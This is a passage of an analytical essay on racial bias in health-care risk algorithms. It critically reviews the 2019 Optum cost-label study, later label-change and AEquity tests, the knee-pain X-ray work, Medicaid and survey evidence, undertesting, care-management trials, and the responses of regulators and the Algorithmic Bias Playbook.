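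The difference between 19.2% and 18.3% doesn't really support the researchers' conclusion that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. It amounts to about 12 patient-years out of 1,300, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.83, so chance could easily explain it. The paper's description of the sample also lists the program as 18.2% Black, which would erase the difference.

The published standard errors are also hard to reconcile with that p-value. The results table gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points for each share, which would make a 0.9-point difference statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03). A simple calculation for 1,300 patient-years gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, which fits the reported p-value much better.

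The last column shows that enrolled patients accounted for 3.3% of all chronic conditions, while a random draw from the same score percentiles would have accounted for 3.4%. By this measure, the people who joined were no sicker than others with the same scores, whatever their race. The doctors may still have chosen well, because they may have known things that a count of diagnoses leaves out, such as that a patient lived alone or kept missing appointments. The simulations also leave out the program's administrative rules.

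The third row is encouraging for a hospital that can't replace its commercial score. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile gave a Black share of 26.9%, close to the 29.2% from dropping the commercial score completely. It also nearly doubled the share of chronic conditions among the people enrolled. Doctors might have used their discretion better if they had been given a prediction of health alongside the cost score, but the study didn't test this.

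### The manufacturer's test on 3.7 million patients

After finishing their study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

The researchers then suggested keeping the same patients, inputs and training process but changing the label. The new label was an index that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%:

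1 − 7,758 ÷ 48,772 = 0.84

An index that gives some weight to cost would normally leave some of the gap. In the earlier example, White patients received $2,000 of care per condition and Black patients received $1,600, so a White patient needed four conditions to reach the $8,000 threshold and a Black patient needed five. If the developer averaged the cost forecast with a health score worth $2,000 per condition for everyone, each condition would add $2,000 to a White patient's index and $1,800 to a Black patient's. The Black patient would then need about 4.4 conditions to reach $8,000. Giving health more weight would bring that figure closer to four.

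The 84% measures a change in a total across all the Black patients in the dataset, not a change in who gets help. Suppose 1,000 Black patients have middling scores and each have 0.2 more conditions than White patients with the same scores. Another 20 have scores high enough for the program and each have one more condition than White patients with the same scores. The total excess is 200 + 20 = 220 conditions. A new label that removed the gap only among the 1,000 would cut the total by 91% without helping the 20 patients near the top, where the program's places are.

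The real index may well have helped at the top too. Checking this would require the gap above the program's threshold, or the Black share of the patients selected, before and after the change. The total also doesn't give the size of the gap for a typical person. If one in ten of the patients was Black, for example, the excess would have averaged 0.13 conditions per Black patient under the old label and 0.02 under the new one.

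The test is also partly circular. A model trained on the index learns to predict health, and the company then judged the model by a measure of health. If both the index and the measure used chronic conditions, a large improvement would be unsurprising. Blood pressure readings or laboratory results, which Obermeyer and colleagues had used at the hospital, would have been a more independent check.

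The result supports one of their main practical claims, that developers can reduce label choice bias without a fairness technique. The company had to choose a better label, which requires knowing what the program is for and which records come closest to measuring that. It did not need a new statistical method to hide race from the model, or different thresholds for different groups.

### AEquity: checking a label with a small sample

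Developers usually have to choose a label before they have a finished model to audit. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, propose a test called AEquity that needs only a small sample of records. It relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. The test works as follows:

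1. Take equal numbers of Black and White patients and use each candidate label to divide them into high-risk and low-risk groups.
2. Train the autoencoder on increasing numbers of records from each racial group, and measure how badly it rebuilds them each time.
3. Fit a curve to these errors and use its curvature to calculate a number called AEq. A higher AEq means that the network would need more examples to learn that group. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 1 means twice as many examples.
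4. Prefer the label with the smallest difference in AEq between the racial groups.

The idea is that if a label picks out Black and White patients who are alike, their records should be about equally hard to learn. Gulamali and colleagues tested this on the three labels from the 2019 study, using 1,024 patients. They presumably used the artificial patients that the 2019 researchers released, since their data were public and the hospital's records are not.

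Among high-risk patients, the difference in AEq was 0.47 when total cost was the label (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), which means one group would need about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. Avoidable cost also produced a significant difference. With chronic conditions as the label, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so there may have been no difference. AEquity therefore led to the same choice of label as the much larger hospital study. Among low-risk patients, all three labels produced significant differences, though the difference was smallest for chronic conditions.

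This is a promising result on a problem whose answer was already known. The difficulty is that AEquity does not measure need. Autor writes label bias in terms of true need, Y*, and the recorded label, Ỹ:

E[Ỹ − Y* | Black] < 0 and E[Ỹ − Y* | White] > 0

On average, the label is too low for Black patients and too high for White patients. AEq does not include Y*. Two groups can be equally hard to learn and still have different needs. They can also differ in AEq because they tend to have different illnesses, even if the label measures need equally well in both.

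Gulamali and colleagues also found differences in AEq between Black and White participants in a national health survey when the label was death within one year (1.00) or five years (0.60). Whether someone has died depends very little on how often they saw a doctor, so a difference in AEq is weak evidence that a label is recorded less accurately for one group. The researchers acknowledge that AEquity cannot pinpoint the cause of a bias and that developers still need to identify a trustworthy label. The method may be most useful for deciding which labels to examine first.

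The method can also indicate that developers should collect more data from one group. On chest X-rays, doing so reduced the gap in AUC between Black and White patients for all nine findings, by 29% to 96.5%. For some findings, such as atelectasis, performance improved in both groups, with AUC rising from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for White patients. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap narrowed by 29%, but neither group benefited because AUC fell by about 0.04 in both.

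### Learning from patients' knee pain

In 2021, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, with three other researchers, tested a change of label on X-rays in a study of knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint wears down. Black patients report considerably more knee pain than White patients, even when radiologists judge their X-rays to be equally bad. Doctors have often attributed the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress. Another possibility is that the radiologists' grading system misses some of the damage. Doctors developed that system, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade (0 to 4), decades ago in White British patients.

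The researchers used 36,369 observations of 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each patient had rated the pain in each knee on a questionnaire scored from 0 (worst) to 100 (no pain). They trained a network to predict this score from the X-ray alone, then tested it on 1,295 patients who were not in the training data, 16% of them Black.

Radiologists' judgments still had a part in the training. The network also had to predict 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the grade, and its penalty was:

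(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

Y is the patient's pain score, each Cⱼ is one of the radiologists' features, the hats mark the network's predictions, and λ sets the weight given to the features. The added feature predictions were meant to steer the network towards medically meaningful parts of the image.

To measure how much of the racial gap in pain each severity measure explained, the researchers fitted this equation:

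pain = a + b × (patient is Black) + c × severity

The number b is the gap that remains between Black and other patients whose knees are equally severe.

| Severity measure | Remaining gap in pain (points) | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | |
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% |

The confidence interval for the 43% runs from 33% to 56%. The network's prediction also explained 32% of the gap in pain by income, compared with 16% for the grade, and 30% of the gap by education, compared with 8% for the grade.

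Networks can recognise race from X-rays, so this one could have learned that Black patients report more pain and predicted more pain for them. That would appear to explain the gap without finding anything wrong in the knee. The researchers found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups. This shows that it found something real in the images, but it could also have used race.

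An experiment they ran for another purpose provides a better check. They retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned how much pain Black patients report. Its predictions still explained about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. That difference could come partly from recognising race and partly from learning about kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients. The experiment can't separate the two, but it suggests that at least a fifth of the gap reflects damage that the grade misses.

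Pain is also a noisy label, since stress and other illnesses affect how much a knee hurts. The network's predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. However, among patients with the same pain at the start, those for whom the network predicted more pain were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits.

The choice of measure could affect who is offered a knee replacement, because surgeons operate more often on patients with higher grades. The researchers counted a knee as potentially eligible if it was both severely painful and severely damaged. When they defined severe damage by the network's prediction instead of the grade, keeping the total number of severely damaged knees the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They calculated only eligibility and did not observe surgeons' decisions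 or whether the additional patients would have recovered well.

A second team has since shown that a network can predict knee pain from X-rays, but not that this explains the racial gap. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained networks on more than 50,000 images, whose predictions accounted for 14% of the variation in pain. In knees that radiologists had graded 0, one of the networks identified a little over half of the cases where the patient reported substantial pain. It was much worse at finding the most painful knees, those with scores below 50. Because such scores are rare, it classified 96% of cases correctly overall but found only 4 of the 472 below 50.

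Hill and colleagues also used images from the same national study, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, so their work is not an independent replication. A replication would need X-rays, pain scores and records of race from other patients. A collection from Emory, described in *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024), has all three, but its pain scores come from routine medical records. Staff often recorded the location only as "leg" or "lower extremity", so readers of those entries can't tell whether the pain was in the knee.

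## Does the finding hold elsewhere, and is illness the right measure of need?

The health-risk study used one hospital's patients, apart from the manufacturer's own check on its national data, but Obermeyer and colleagues called the algorithm "emblematic of a generalized approach to risk prediction in the health sector", one that companies, non-profit hospitals and government agencies all use. Some later summaries wrongly describe the researchers as more cautious. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article, says they explicitly warned that their findings might not apply beyond one algorithm at one medical center. The closest caveat in the 2019 paper is that other developers might not be as quick to work on a fix as this manufacturer was.

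Their claim depends mainly on other algorithms sharing the same label. If they also predict cost, and health systems elsewhere also spend less on equally sick Black patients, the same bias should appear. In a 2021 guide quoted by Manski (2022) in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, Obermeyer, Mullainathan and others reported that algorithms aimed at the wrong target were "far more common" in their work than algorithms that aimed at the right one but missed it. But the algorithms they had worked on were not a random sample, so the claim needs tests on other data.

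### A national survey

Two IBM researchers, Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), published an early test in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*. The survey, run by the US government, follows families for two years and weights their answers to represent everyone in the country outside the military and institutions. The researchers selected the 10% of people with the highest spending in the second year and compared their health in the first year, using people's ratings of their own physical health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor).

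| | White, 2014–15 | Black, 2014–15 | White, 2015–16 | Black, 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | | | | |
| Conditions | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.97 | 1.8 |
| Self-rated health | 2.12 | 2.19 | 2.08 | 2.23 |
| **Top tenth by spending** | | | | |
| Share of the group in it | 10.6% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Average spending | $40,400 | $37,500 | $34,700 | $36,200 |
| Conditions | 3.69 | 3.74 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
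| Self-rated health | 2.98 | 3.09 | 2.84 | 3.01 |

Black people in the top tenth had 9% more conditions than White people in the later survey but only 1% more in the earlier one. At the hospital, the difference at the 97th percentile was 26%. The survey paper gives no margins of error, so the 9% could be partly chance.

The researchers also trained a model on the earlier survey to predict who would be in the top tenth, then applied it to the later one. Among the people it ranked highest, Black people had 5.18 conditions on average and White people had 4.89, a difference of 6%. The gap in later hospital use was much larger: Black people spent an average of 2.58 nights in hospital and White people 1.32.

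This looks like the hospital result on a smaller scale, but the model, unlike the commercial algorithm, used race as an input. Using race can lead a cost model to rank Black people lower, so it may account for some of the 6%.

Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy then retrained the model using reweighing, which gives training cases different weights so that race and high spending are no longer linked. The share of Black people in the predicted top tenth rose from 6.8% to 11%. Their average number of conditions fell slightly below that of White people (4.84 compared with 4.96), but they still spent more nights in hospital than White people in that group. Balanced accuracy dropped from almost 73% to a little over 71%. Reweighing therefore helped without a new label, though it may mostly have undone the effect of including race.

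### Medicaid patients and veterans

Medicaid charges patients little or nothing for care, so differences in what people can afford should matter less. Wallace, Lollo and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization*, analyzed the 2016 records of 1.97 million Black and White enrollees in three Southern or Midwestern states. They calculated how much less Medicaid spent per year on Black enrollees than on White enrollees, adjusting for additional differences between the groups at each step.

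| Differences accounted for | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, type of eligibility and zip code | $620 | $518 |
| Also recorded health conditions | $413 | $293 |
| Also the patient's usual doctor or clinic | $317 | $256 |

This strongly supports the spending gap, the main step in the 2019 explanation. It also suggests that where people go for care explains only a small part of the gap, because most of it remained among adults with the same usual doctor or clinic. Some of the gap was in spending on medicines. Black adults with diagnosed diabetes filled about one fewer diabetes prescription a year than comparable White adults, although Black adults with high blood pressure filled more prescriptions for that condition.

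Wallace and colleagues also built a risk score that predicted spending from age, sex, eligibility and recorded conditions, without race. At nearly every level of the score, Black enrollees cost less than White enrollees, whereas the commercial score matched both groups' costs closely. A health plan using the Medicaid score would rank Black enrollees higher than a plan ranking by actual spending would, which reduces the disadvantage. One likely reason is that the score left out past spending. The study can't show whether Black enrollees were sicker at the same score, because the score was largely a weighted count of recorded illnesses.

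Patel, Baum and Basu (2024), in *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, found the opposite error in a standard Medicaid cost model. They tested it on 2.6 million people in six states, using records from the first months after enrollment to predict costs in the next six months. The predicted costs were too low for Black patients and too high for White patients, with errors of $11 to $46 a month. Black patients would therefore rank too low even if the plan's only concern were cost.

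The two Medicaid results may differ because Wallace and colleagues used diagnoses from the same year as the spending. New enrollees have had little time to receive diagnoses, and if Black patients take longer to be diagnosed, their early scores will be too low. Nobody has tested this explanation. The standard model also accounted for at most 5% of the variation in costs, so its predictions for a group could have been wrong for many reasons.

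Patel and colleagues, some of whom worked for the health-care company Waymark, also trained a model on data from 26 states and Washington, DC, to predict emergency visits and hospital stays that better primary care might have prevented. These outcomes still measure use of care rather than illness. The model identified 9.7% of the Black patients who went on to have such a visit or stay, compared with 8.9% of White and 6.5% of Hispanic patients. This reversed the usual gap between Black and White patients, though the model missed about nine in ten of these patients in every group.

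The Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Need models predict hospital stays and deaths rather than cost, but they may also be biased. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) describes an unpublished analysis suggesting that the model for death within a year flags too few Black veterans. Age has the most influence on that model, and Black veterans tend to die younger, so it may underestimate their risk. Death is about as direct a label as medicine offers, so if the analysis holds up, replacing cost with a better label will not always be enough to remove racial bias.

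For many other models, there is no evidence comparing performance by race. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) examined four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, including one in the widely used Johns Hopkins ACG system. None of the studies validating those models had compared their performance for Black and White patients. The researchers were concerned that all four predict hospital use, which depends on access to care as well as need, but they did not measure whether this caused a racial gap.

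The spending gap is well supported outside the original hospital. There is much less evidence on whether other commercial scores rank healthier White patients alongside sicker Black patients, and the survey suggests that the size of any such health gap can vary a lot.

### Illness that nobody recorded

All these comparisons rely on diagnoses, but a person who never sees a doctor can have undiagnosed diabetes. Missed diagnoses may explain why Black respondents in the survey had fewer diagnosed conditions than White respondents but rated their health as worse. Differences in age, or in how people use a five-point scale, could also explain this.

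Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied what happens when developers treat untested patients as healthy. Let y be 1 if a patient has a disease and 0 if not. The label ỹ then follows this rule:

ỹ = y if a doctor tested the patient, and ỹ = 0 otherwise

If doctors test fewer of the sick people in one group, that group will look healthier in the records than it is.

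Chang and colleagues distinguish undertesting, which means less testing at the same risk, from a difference in overall testing rates. Doctors might reasonably test one group less because its risk is lower. Equal testing rates can also hide undertesting if one group is sicker and should get more tests.

At the hospital, undertesting of Black patients would make the 2019 estimate too small. The true ratio of illness is the recorded ratio multiplied by the relative completeness of the records:

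true ratio = (4.8 ÷ 3.8) × (share recorded for White patients ÷ share recorded for Black patients)

If doctors had recorded 90% of White patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients', the true averages would be about 4.2 and 6.0, a gap of 42% instead of 26%. For missing diagnoses to explain the whole gap, doctors would have to have recorded a much larger share of Black patients' conditions, such as 90% compared with 71% for White patients. They may have recorded a somewhat larger share, because Black patients had more hospital stays, when doctors often list everything that is wrong. But Black patients also had fewer outpatient visits, and a difference that big seems unlikely.

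The correction is probably small near the top of the ranking, where patients see doctors often, but it may be much larger near the bottom. Someone who avoids doctors has low costs and few diagnoses, so the algorithm gives them a low score and the health count makes that score look right. The hospital didn't consider anyone below the 55th percentile, so undiagnosed patients near the bottom are also the least likely to get help.

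A count of recorded conditions has the same weakness when used as a training label. A model trained on it learns to rank people with undiagnosed illnesses as healthy, and if doctors use the model's scores to decide whom to test, those people may stay undiagnosed.

Undertesting a group doesn't always make a model perform worse for that group than for others. Chang and colleagues proved that it creates no gap in AUC when the groups have the same mix of characteristics and those characteristics predict disease equally in each group. The model can't distinguish the groups, so missed cases in one affect its predictions for both. They also proved, under simplified conditions, that when the mixes differ, undertesting the lower-risk group creates no gap but undertesting the higher-risk group can. Black patients were the sicker group at the hospital, so the result for lower-risk groups doesn't apply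 to them.

The hospital's laboratory results only partly answer the objection, because doctors order blood tests when they are worried, and so the patients who get them are not typical. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which data on how doctors had ordered tests predicted three-year survival better than patients' physiology did.

An invented example shows how much selective testing could matter. Suppose half of the people in each group have an HbA1c (a measure of blood sugar) of 5.5% and half have 6.5%, so both groups average 6.0%. If doctors test every White patient, every Black patient with high blood sugar, and half of the other Black patients, the average among tested Black patients will be about 6.2%, or 0.2 points higher than the White average. The hospital's difference at equal scores was 0.6 points, so to explain all of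 it, testing would have to be extremely selective or blood sugar would have to vary much more than in this example.

Blood pressure is better evidence, because staff take it at most visits whether or not they suspect a problem. It was also worse for Black patients than for White patients with the same scores. Neither measurement includes people who never visited. To include them, researchers would have to test a random sample of everyone the health plan covers, as the survey behind the diabetes models did for the general population.

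### Do the sickest patients benefit most?

Even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the right patients for a care management program. The usual argument for choosing by need has three premises:

1. The program improves patients' health or prevents expensive crises.
2. Patients with the greatest needs gain the most from it.
3. The score identifies the patients with the greatest needs.

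The evidence of racial bias is about the third premise. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged the second as a "key assumption" that health systems make, and pointed out that choosing patients properly would require estimating how the program affects each person. For a patient with characteristics x, that effect is:

benefit(x) = E[health with the program | x] − E[health without it | x]

How sick patients are indicates how they would fare without the program, but not how much the program would help them. A patient dying of heart failure might have 3.0 hospital stays without the program and 2.9 with it, while a patient with badly controlled diabetes might have 1.5 without it and 0.9 with it. The first patient is sicker, but the second gains six times as much. A health system might still decide to put the sickest first, but that would be a moral choice, not a prediction about benefit.

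The first premise also looks weaker than it did in 2019, when Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that these programs were widely considered effective. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, published the following year, Amy Finkelstein and others reported a randomized trial of a well-known program in Camden, New Jersey. They enrolled 800 people with several chronic illnesses, complicated social needs and at least two hospital stays in six months. After discharge, half got help from a team that included nurses, social workers and health coaches, and the other half got the usual care.

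Within 180 days, 62.3% of the program group and 61.7% of the usual-care group had returned to hospital. After adjustment, the program group's rate was 0.8 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 6.0 points lower to 7.6 points higher. The trial's results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

Admissions in the program group fell by 38 percentage points from the six months before enrollment to the six months after, but they fell by a similar amount in the control group. Without that comparison, the program would have seemed very successful. People enter such programs when they are at their worst, and many would improve anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The *Hotspotters Project*, a Dutch trial whose protocol appeared in 2025, tries to account for this by starting its program at different times in different places, so that researchers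 can see how patients' use of care changes before they get any help.

One explanation for the Camden result is that the team didn't deliver the care it had planned. According to *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*, a 2022 review, the team managed the planned home visit and doctor's appointment less than 30% of the time. Some patients had no stable home or telephone, and doctors had few free appointments. But *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination* (Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues, 2024) found that the program got more people to see a doctor outside hospital. The increase was 15 percentage points two weeks after discharge, and it lasted for a year. Better coordination may not be enough to keep such ill people out of hospital.

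This trial tested whether one very sick group benefited. It did not test whether sicker people benefit more than healthier ones, which would take far more patients. The margin of error on the overall effect was about 7 percentage points. If researchers split the 800 patients into a sicker and a healthier half, the margin on the difference between the two effects would be about 14 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take roughly 16,000 patients. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, also cautioned that the trial was too small to measure effects in particular subgroups.

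Benefit may depend on something other than how much care people use. In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) estimated how likely each person in the program and control groups was to participate actively. Among the 20% most likely to participate actively, people in the program averaged 1.22 hospital stays over 180 days, compared with 1.57 in the control group. The adjusted reduction was 26% (confidence interval 1% to 44%).

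These patients had been in hospital less often before the trial than the others, yet they were much more likely to have kidney disease (52% compared with 32% of all participants) or chronic lung disease (68% compared with 45%). This is slight evidence against choosing people by past hospital use, and it doesn't suggest that the program is useless for people with chronic illness. The evidence is weak because the fifth contained only 156 people, the researchers tried many cut-offs and outcomes, and some of the researchers worked for the organization that runs the program.

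Other trials of similar programs have had mixed results. In *Effectiveness of Telephone-Based Health Coaching for Patients with Chronic Conditions*, a German trial from 2016, coaching didn't significantly delay patients' return to hospital in any of three groups. Coached patients with heart failure had fewer admissions (p = 0.012), but in a broader group with chronic illnesses, coached patients were slightly more likely to return. In *Patient Activation, Depressive Symptoms, and Self-Rated Health*, a 2021 trial at clinics in the northwestern United States, both groups improved. Depression improved more with the intensive program, but patients in that program started with worse symptoms and so had more room to recover.

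These results weaken the case for illness as the ideal target, but they don't strengthen the case for total cost. Giving Black patients the same rank as White patients with one condition fewer would be justified only if the program's benefit levelled off or fell at around four conditions, and nobody has shown that it does. Much of the Black patients' extra illness was treatable. Obermeyer and colleagues looked at blood sugar and blood pressure partly because people with severe, poorly controlled disease might gain a lot from closer care. If the programs do little for anyone, however, a patient who misses a place loses less than the 2019 paper implies.

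### Programs that exist to save money

A health system could reply that it runs the program to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accepted that cost is a reasonable label for that purpose, since the patients with the highest future costs could offer the largest savings. Saving money is a legitimate aim, and the savings could also pay for more places in the program.

But the program may not save the most money on the patients who cost the most. Suppose one patient will cost $60,000 next year, all of it for a cancer drug, and another will cost $25,000, including $20,000 for emergency visits and hospital stays. A ranking by total cost puts the first patient ahead, even though a program that prevents a tenth of emergency and hospital costs would save nothing on the first patient and $2,000 on the second.

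In the hospital data, the patients selected by the researchers' avoidable-cost model accounted for about 15% more emergency and hospital spending than the same number selected by their total-cost model. A manager who cared only about savings would therefore have good reason to prefer the avoidable-cost model, which also selected more Black patients.

"Avoidable" overstates how much of this spending could be prevented, since it includes every emergency visit and hospital stay, even one after a car crash. In Camden, nurses and social workers spent months working with people who had very high hospital use but did not measurably reduce their readmissions. A health system that wants savings would do better to run a trial of its own program first, then train a model to find the kinds of patients whose costs fell.

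## What did the manufacturer, health systems and regulators do in response?

The 2019 paper did not name the company behind the risk score. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings. Other journalists soon identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, which is part of UnitedHealth Group, the owner of the largest US health insurer.

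### Optum's defence

UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that Impact Pro's cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do" (Government Technology, *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*). That was true, but it did not answer the study's finding that the score was biased because it predicted cost so well.

Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum also called the study's conclusions "misleading", because the cost model was only one of many things a health system should consider, and the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The company also said that Impact Pro used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in a patient's care. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, said in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* that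 the study covered one medical center and that good practice is to choose patients using more than cost.

Some customers used the algorithm only alongside other information. Christine Vogeli, who worked on the 2019 study, said her team at Partners HealthCare in Massachusetts decided to do this after first trying the algorithm, when they mapped the highest scores and found them concentrated in some of Boston's most affluent suburbs.

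The hospital in the study relied on the score much more heavily, and there is little sign that its doctors corrected the bias. Optum was right that the hospital shared responsibility, but a buyer must know that a score predicts cost before it can compensate for that. Obermeyer told the Senate in 2024 that many developers describe cost predictors as measures of "health risks" or "health needs".

### New York and the Senate

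On 25 October 2019, the day the paper appeared in print, New York's insurance regulator and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to investigate and either show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. The letter called the results "unlawful in New York", whether or not anyone had intended them.

The regulators understood how the bias arose, and in their letter they objected to ranking patients by past spending and said that the program underestimated Black patients' health needs. If they had instead demanded proof that the program was accurate, the company could have replied with its cost figures.

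In December, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to UnitedHealth, Blue Cross Blue Shield, Cigna, Humana and Aetna. They asked for details of the companies' algorithms and of any safeguards against bias, according to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Wyden's office. They also asked the Federal Trade Commission to commit to investigating discriminatory algorithms. They asked the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public insurance programs, what it was doing about the problem.

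Fierce Healthcare's *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias* reported that the senators asked insurers, among other things, whether diverse teams built their algorithms and whether the companies routinely audited them. A company with a biased cost score could truthfully have answered yes to both, since Impact Pro did well on the industry's usual audit.

Wyden and Booker had introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act earlier that year, which would make companies assess their algorithms and fix discriminatory ones. Wyden was still arguing for the bill in February 2024, when he told the Senate Finance Committee that the federal health department did not yet oversee systems like Optum's.

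### Did Optum change the product?

Optum's engineers built a less biased version with Obermeyer, who worked unpaid. In a test on the company's national data, the new label reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same risk score by 84%. However, no public document appears to show that Optum replaced the cost score in the product it sold.

At the Senate Finance Committee's February 2024 hearing, published as *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), Obermeyer said it was "not totally clear" whether the company was selling the new version of its algorithm or the original. He also said that none of the companies with cost-based algorithms had publicly disavowed them.

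His written testimony went further and said that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He may well have been right, since he had worked with many insurers and health systems. But his evidence at the hearing was that no company had announced a change, and a company might change its product quietly to avoid admitting the old one was biased.

At the hearing, Wyden also asked whether it would be fair to say that 100 million patients were still being discriminated against. Obermeyer replied only that he believed the cost-predicting algorithms were still in use. Wyden then told two other senators that, in Obermeyer's judgment, 100 million patients were still victims of algorithmic bias. Wyden had rounded that figure down from 150 million, which counts everyone whom such algorithms scored each year rather than only those who missed out on help.

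### The Algorithmic Bias Playbook

The researchers tried to reach other health systems directly. In November 2019 the University of Chicago's business school started an Algorithmic Bias Initiative, and in June 2021 it published a free four-step manual, *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021).

The Playbook's first step is to list every algorithm the organization uses. This is harder than it sounds, because staff may not think of a triage score or a scheduling tool as an algorithm. The Playbook defines an algorithm as any quantitative information given to a decision-maker to inform a decision, which would include a score a nurse adds up on paper. It suggests searching health records for fields with names like "score", "risk" or "index", and making one senior executive responsible for the list.

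The second step is to write down what each algorithm ought to predict (its ideal target) and what it does predict (its actual target). The way to find the ideal target is to ask what decision the algorithm informs. In the example that the manual works through, a team leader says that the software predicts "risk", and only the developer's promotional material reveals that this means next year's costs. These are some of the other mismatches that the researchers found in their work with health organizations:

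| Tool | Ideal target | Actual target | Why this may cause bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage index | A condition needing immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient is likely to use | Resource use varies by race and insurance |
| Missed-appointment predictor | Choosing not to come | Missing an appointment for any reason | Some patients have no transport or can't leave work |
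| Mobility score at discharge | Being unable to live at home without help | Physical movement and daily activities | The same limitation is harder to manage on a low income |
| Predictor of new disease | Developing the disease | A diagnosis code on a bill | Coding varies by doctor, hospital and insurer |

Software can't do this step, because someone has to decide what the score is for.

The organization then tests the algorithm as the 2019 study did, by comparing the ideal target across groups of patients with equal scores. The Playbook recommends repeating the test with several measures of health, because each has its own gaps.

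A health plan that has no record of its members' race can estimate it from surnames and addresses. The errors in those estimates usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose that at some score Black patients have 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients have 3.8. If only 80% of the people whom the method classes as Black are Black, and 95% of those it classes as White are White, the measured averages will be:

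Classed as Black: 0.80 × 4.8 + 0.20 × 3.8 = 4.60

Classed as White: 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 3.8 = 3.85

The measured gap is 0.75 conditions instead of 1.0, assuming that errors in guessing race are unrelated to how sick people are. When the plan has had to guess race, a small measured gap is therefore weak evidence that the true gap is small.

The right statistic depends on the decision. Calibration suits a care management program, where places are scarce. Sensitivity matters more in emergency triage, because a missed heart attack can be fatal, while a quick first look at a patient who turns out to be fine does little harm. At one large academic medical center, the researchers asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss. The existing triage index caught those conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients, though the manual gives no figures.

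The third step is to retrain the algorithm on a label closer to the ideal target, then repeat the test. If nobody can fix the algorithm, the organization should stop using it. Sometimes the better label doesn't exist yet. One organization wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes, but many people had never had a blood test, and an ordinary model would have treated them as healthy. The organization trained a model only on people who had been tested, used it to score everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest scores. The results would show whether a model trained on tested people works for the rest.

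The manual suggests retraining on the same measures that revealed the bias, which makes the second test partly circular, like the manufacturer's own test. Keeping one measure out of training would make that test more convincing.

The fourth step is to make all this routine, with written records for each algorithm, regular audits, and a way for staff to report concerns without fear of punishment.

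Most of what is known about the manual's use comes from the people who produced it. They say they have worked with dozens of organizations, and they thank Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina, Harvard Pilgrim Health Care and the emergency department at Brigham and Women's Hospital, among others. Emily Bembeneck, one of the manual's writers, said in UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups* that "people came to us". These accounts are good evidence of interest, but they don't show how many organizations finished the four steps or how many patients got help as a result.

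A team using the manual would have caught the cost proxy, since its writers built it around that case. The manual might also have helped with the chest X-rays, though they did not design it for that. Once a team writes down that the ideal target is collapsed lungs nobody has noticed, it is fairly obvious that patients with a chest drain are the wrong ones to test on. But the testing step calls for comparing groups of people, such as Black and White patients or rural and urban ones, so a team that followed it literally could still miss the problem with chest drains.

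### Labels and outside testing

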